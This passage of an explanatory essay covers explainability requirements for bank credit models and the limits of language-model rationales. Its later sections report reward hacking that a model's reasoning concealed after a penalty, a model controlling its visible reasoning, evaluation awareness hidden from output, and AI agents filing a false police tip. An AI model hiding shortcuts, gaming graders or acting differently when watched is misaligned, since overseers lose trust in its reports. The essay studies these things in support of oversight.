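Regulation seems to have been a major reason for providing explanations. One interviewee who certifies AI systems said a financial product would not get approval without explainability. An executive at an AI vendor in a market with weaker rules said, "I don't really get the questions." Two project managers at one bank believed that European authorities did not allow black-box models in decision-making. The authorities are probably less strict than that, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit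 risk.

The sample was mostly European, came partly from the researchers' own network, and included no loan applicants. In this study, "ease of understanding" means that a bank employee can use and defend the output, not that a customer can challenge it. If banks explain models mainly because supervisors ask, the wording of the supervisors' rules matters a lot.

### The rules in late 2026

American supervisors have become less demanding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a covering letter to the April guidance, replaced rules from 2011 and 2021. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from a threshold of $1 billion. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can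 still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models, including those that score loan applications. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls.

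At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and its handbook on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook required a bank to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its specific use when the model's design was difficult to evaluate. The new guidance does not mention explainability by name.

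In November the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers agentic systems and a range of uses, including credit decisions, and has components on testing, documentation, compliance and human control. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners should adapt their work to the importance of each use and not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much authority they give the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication.

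This classification is sensible for a simple model used for important decisions, because the bank still needs to check it. But a bank could also give an opaque model and a readable scorecard the same rating if they do the same job. The rating also depends heavily on whether the bank counts consequences for applicants as well as for itself, because refusing one €5,000 loan hardly affects the bank but may matter greatly to the applicant.

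The framework sets no expectations for banks, and they need not use it to assess their own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It may still influence them. Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it is not legally binding.

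Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers model risk at banks and insurers, including risk from AI. Its 2023 draft was the only guideline in Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' review to state explicitly that validators should make sure a model was understandable to the relevant stakeholders. In July, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that firms had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A firm could do this with a technical file that its customers never see.

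### Protection for the bank and reasons for the applicant

Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's framework in November 2026. The group argued that the framework does not address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) also reports the group's complaint that the framework omits the basic principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. In a broader report, Better Markets called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI.

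American applicants already have a legal right to the principal reasons for a refusal, and a supervisor's guidance can't remove it, so the proposed guarantee would add less than it seems to. Independent audits would be more useful, because lenders now do most of the checks on whether the stated reasons match the model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in model risk management. Existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to customers affected by its models, and the researchers want them to include simple explanations and a way to complain. They add that a lack of explainability would limit these duties too. They also justify the duties partly by a risk to the firm again, since neglecting them could damage its reputation.

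Supporters of complex models reply that accuracy also protects applicants. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists fewer mistaken denials and fewer loans to people who can't repay among the benefits of machine learning. Suppose a readable scorecard wrongly refuses 500 creditworthy people a year and an opaque model would wrongly refuse only 400. If nobody appeals, the opaque model is better for applicants. The scorecard is better only if its clearer reasons help at least 101 more people get their refusals reversed than the opaque model's reasons would.

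Whether that could happen depends on how many of the 500 had errors in their records, which clear reasons can help people find, and how many had correct records but inaccurate scores. A lender could find out by investigating a random sample of refused applications and contacting the applicants to check their data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not list this check among the compensating controls, although it would show a supervisor whether a waiver was depriving applicants of a chance to correct mistakes.

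Human review is the control most likely to help an individual, since a person can listen to an objection, but some officials doubt that it is a good safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more than human review. In June, the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers who adopt AI (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

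The case of the loan applicant whose file included €3,000 of debt she had already repaid shows one reason for doubt. An employee reviewing the bank's decision would see the same false record that the model used and would probably confirm the refusal. Unless the employee asked her to check the figures, the bank could report that a person had examined every refusal while the mistake remained.

Making a senior manager accountable prevents her from blaming the vendor or the employee who approved the model's output, and gives her a reason to pay for better checks. But if the model is opaque and its explanations are unreliable, she can't give the applicant the true reasons for a refusal either. She can order a new review or overrule the refusal, but only if the applicant can reach her.

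## Language models: written reasoning offered as explanation

The American guidance on model risk excludes language models, so a bank that uses one has to choose its own controls. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Companies use these models to summarise loan files, answer customers and draft engineering documents. Unlike a credit-scoring model, a language model can also explain its answer in writing. This explanation is further output from the same opaque model, and it may not match what the model computed. It usually reads well, which makes it attractive to teams that struggle to explain SHAP charts to their clients.

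### Attribution over a long text

Feature attribution works best with a few named inputs. The refused loan applicant had three inputs, which make eight combinations. A 500-word letter has 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of words present or absent, a number with 151 digits. SHAP can sample these, but 2,000 runs of a large model at two seconds each would still take more than an hour.

A credit model also returns a single score, whereas a language model that replies in 200 words produces 200 outputs, each with its own attribution. If the input is a 500-word letter, the full explanation would contain 100,000 figures.

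Single words are poor units of explanation because their meaning depends on the words around them. Suppose a model deducts 10 points for a late payment, and an applicant's file contains the entry "Payment: not late". The model correctly deducts nothing. The Shapley calculation adds "not" and "late" in both possible orders and averages their effects. If "late" is added first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and "not" then restores them. If "not" is added first, neither word changes the score. On average, "late" lowers the score by 5 points and "not" raises it by 5. Both figures are correct, but a customer who paid on time would see a chart in which the word "late" counted against her.

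### Fifteen interviews about explaining language systems

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people in nine countries between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten worked in industry, mostly as data scientists, and five were academics, though the researchers give the split as nine and six when discussing the study's limits. The interviewees' systems did tasks such as matching CVs to jobs, detecting hate speech, and accepting or rejecting insurance claims.

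Eight interviewees used SHAP and seven used LIME. Six used gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals to calculate how sensitive its output is to each word. A model steward at a financial company also used decision trees to classify texts.

Only four of the fifteen considered their methods sufficient for their purposes. That is a poor result for seven of them in particular, who had worked on projects in which explainability was a main requirement. The interviews revealed ten obstacles, which Dhaini and colleagues sort into six groups:

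- **Concepts:** unclear terms and guidelines, explanations that clients can't follow, and uncertainty about what laws such as the AI Act require.
- **Computing:** high memory and processing needs, slow explanations, and models too large for the usual methods.
- **Performance:** models that are explainable by design often perform worse.
- **Evaluation:** no agreed measures, benchmarks or known correct explanations.
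- **Tools:** software libraries that nobody maintains.
- **Language and subject:** weaker explanations for text in languages other than English, and engineers who can't judge explanations in fields such as medicine.

Some interviewees wanted datasets in which people had written the correct explanation for each case, to make evaluation easier. But comparing a method's output with these explanations, like checking it against experts' judgement, could result in a low score even if the method accurately exposed a model's strange reasons.

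Many of the interviewees' systems sorted texts into categories, the task that suits SHAP and LIME best, but most interviewees were still dissatisfied. Dhaini and colleagues write that the two methods can't be applied directly to large language models because they would need too much computation and memory. They also point out that many tasks don't need such a large model. A company that only wants to sort complaints by subject can train a small classifier and explain that, but one that wants a system to read a long file and write an assessment needs another kind of explanation.

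### Citations, rationales, logs and samples

Product teams have four common substitutes. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A lender has a language model read each applicant's file and recommend a decision. The lender refuses one applicant, whose credit report on page 3 of the file lists debts of €12,000. A letter from another bank on page 40 confirms that she has repaid €3,000 of this. The model recommends refusal because her debts exceed €10,000, and cites page 3.

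The citation lets an employee confirm within a minute that the file contains the figure. It doesn't show that the figure led to the recommendation, because a model can attach a suitable source to a conclusion it would have produced anyway. The citation also gives the employee no reason to turn to page 40.

The rationale, "her debts exceed the limit", is easy to understand and may be what the applicant receives. In the ISO/IEC specification's terms, it could be merely a justification, a ground that is sufficient for the refusal but had no effect on the decision. If the model wrote the rationale after the recommendation, the rationale can't have influenced it. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought, can influence the answer, because the model produces each word from all the words before it. But part of the computation takes place in the network's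 internal numbers and never appears in the text.

The lender can test the rationale by changing the debts in the file to €9,000 and running the model again. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the lender should run each version perhaps 20 times. If the model recommends refusal in 18 runs with the higher figure and 17 with the lower one, the debts made little difference and the rationale is misleading.

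A step log records which documents the model opened, what it searched for and what each tool returned. The software around the model writes the log, so the model's wording can't change it. The AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation, explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that people can judge whether a system works as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If the log shows that the model never opened page 40, the lender has found the likely cause of the mistake. But if the model did open the letter, the log can't show why the letter had no effect.

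Finally, employees can check a random sample of recommendations. If 10 out of 200 are wrong, the error rate is 5 percent, with a Wilson interval from 2.7 to 9 percent. This is another post-decision statistic, so it can't give the applicant a reason. Unlike with repayment figures, though, employees don't have to wait to see who repays, because they can compare a refusal with the file and the lender's policy. They do have to read the whole file, because someone who checks only the cited pages would mark the recommendation about this applicant as correct.

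### Design tools in regulated industries

In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in regulated fields, including aerospace, medical devices and energy, about AI tools that mostly came without such aids. The engineers used products such as DiagramGPT and ChatGPT to turn written requirements into design diagrams. Three of the ten had stopped using the tools.

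Nine of them complained of opaque outputs. Diagrams omitted required components without explanation. In a medical project, a tool had assumed a default delay before the device would escalate an alert. An engineer in the energy industry found that "load balancer" had been rendered as a device that distributes network traffic, when in a power grid it means equipment that redistributes electrical load.

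The engineers made up for the missing explanations with manual work. They traced diagrams back to the source text, held review meetings with safety experts, and kept records of recurring errors that they could show to auditors. One telecommunications team had planned two weeks for a design phase and needed almost six. An engineer in industrial automation said that checking the output took longer than doing the task by hand. The energy engineer's team didn't show the diagrams to outsiders because it couldn't explain them.

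Several engineers also used a traceability matrix, a table that links requirements to the parts of a design that fulfil them. If a document contains 40 requirements and the matrix has no matching diagram element for three of them, the team knows which three are missing from the design.

Participants most wanted automatic source tracing, which would let an engineer click on a component and see the requirement behind it. One participant thought it could save days or even weeks. It would speed up checking the components in the diagram, but it wouldn't reveal any that the tool had left out. To catch omissions, the software would also have to list the requirements that have no counterpart in the design. Similarly, the lender could have its software list every document in the applicant's file that the recommendation doesn't cite, which would include the letter on page 40.

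Participants blamed the delays on the lack of explanations, but many of their examples were errors by the tools. A tool that showed how it had interpreted "load balancer" would still have drawn the wrong diagram, although the engineer would have noticed sooner. More accurate tools would also have saved time, and ten interviews can't separate the effect of missing explanations from the effect of errors.

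The engineers also wanted tools to justify each design choice by referring to the relevant safety standard. A language model can easily write such justifications, but how reliable they are depends partly on how its developer trained it.

### How a penalty made the reasoning less faithful

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of solving it, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

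Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, from an invented starting point of 1,000, the figures work out as follows:

| | Start of training | End of training |
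|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned in the reasoning | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

In this calculation, shortcuts that the reasoning mentions fall by only about 10 percent, while hacking-related terms fall by 61 percent. The model may therefore also have used fewer or milder words to describe the shortcuts it still mentioned. An inspector who searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

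Reinforcement learning can lead a model to use shortcuts that its written reasoning doesn't mention. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, and the grader takes off half a point when it detects a shortcut. On a hard task, honest attempts pass one time in five and so earn 0.2 points on average. A shortcut that the reasoning describes earns 0.5. If the reasoning leaves the shortcut out and the grader misses it, the attempt earns the full point. Training therefore favours unmentioned shortcuts, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

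In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the reasoning already omitted about one shortcut in nine at the beginning of training, which is concerning in itself. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

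A lender could create the same pressure with good intentions. Suppose its compliance staff rate the model's rationales, giving low marks to any that mention an applicant's postcode, and engineers use the ratings for further training. The model may then stop mentioning postcodes but keep using them, and the lender would lose the evidence of the problem. To stop the model from using postcodes, the engineers would have to keep them out of the file or penalise recommendations that change when only the postcode changes.

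In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most advanced models. Developers can miss such a change if they have no test for it. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling the content of its reasoning, but that the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when the model came out.

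In July 2025 about forty researchers, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on developers to build standardised evaluations of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). They wanted developers to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model. Such evaluations would help a company choose between models, but would not show whether the reasoning behind a particular recommendation was complete.

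### What laboratories can read inside a model

A laboratory with access to a model's internal numbers can look for things that the written reasoning leaves out. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

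One of Anthropic's reasons is that its newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Investigators want to know what caused the model to act as it did, and they can't assume that its own account is complete.

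The more promising approach translates internal activity into text. While a language model processes a sentence, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model to work as a pair. The first copy, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation:

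h → V(h) = description → R(description) = ĥ

Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ. The process resembles one person describing a drawing over the telephone while another tries to redraw it. If the copy resembles the original, the description must have carried information about it. But parts of the description could still be false if the second person had learned to ignore them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable.

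The descriptions nevertheless proved useful. They became more informative during training on all three models tested, and they revealed facts a model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped uncover cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its written output did not mention this. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* puts the share of such cases at 26 percent for one set of programming problems. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods.

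That confirmation is necessary because, according to the same post, the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network from which the activation comes. The post also warns that developers might reward models for harmless-looking descriptions, which could make the descriptions unreliable as evidence, as Google's penalty did to the written reasoning.

A plausible description can even come from a model that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues point to similar false findings in AI, where feature attribution and several methods for studying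 a network's internals have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

Anthropic already bases monitors of its production models on tools that translate activations. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Most companies could not use methods that describe a model's activations on a model they rent, because the developer does not give them the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their code and trained versions for several open models, which a lender could run on its own computers. If a description indicated that the model had registered the applicant's sex, the lender would still not know whether this had affected the recommendation. To find out, the lender would have to change only the applicant's sex in the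 file and run the model again.
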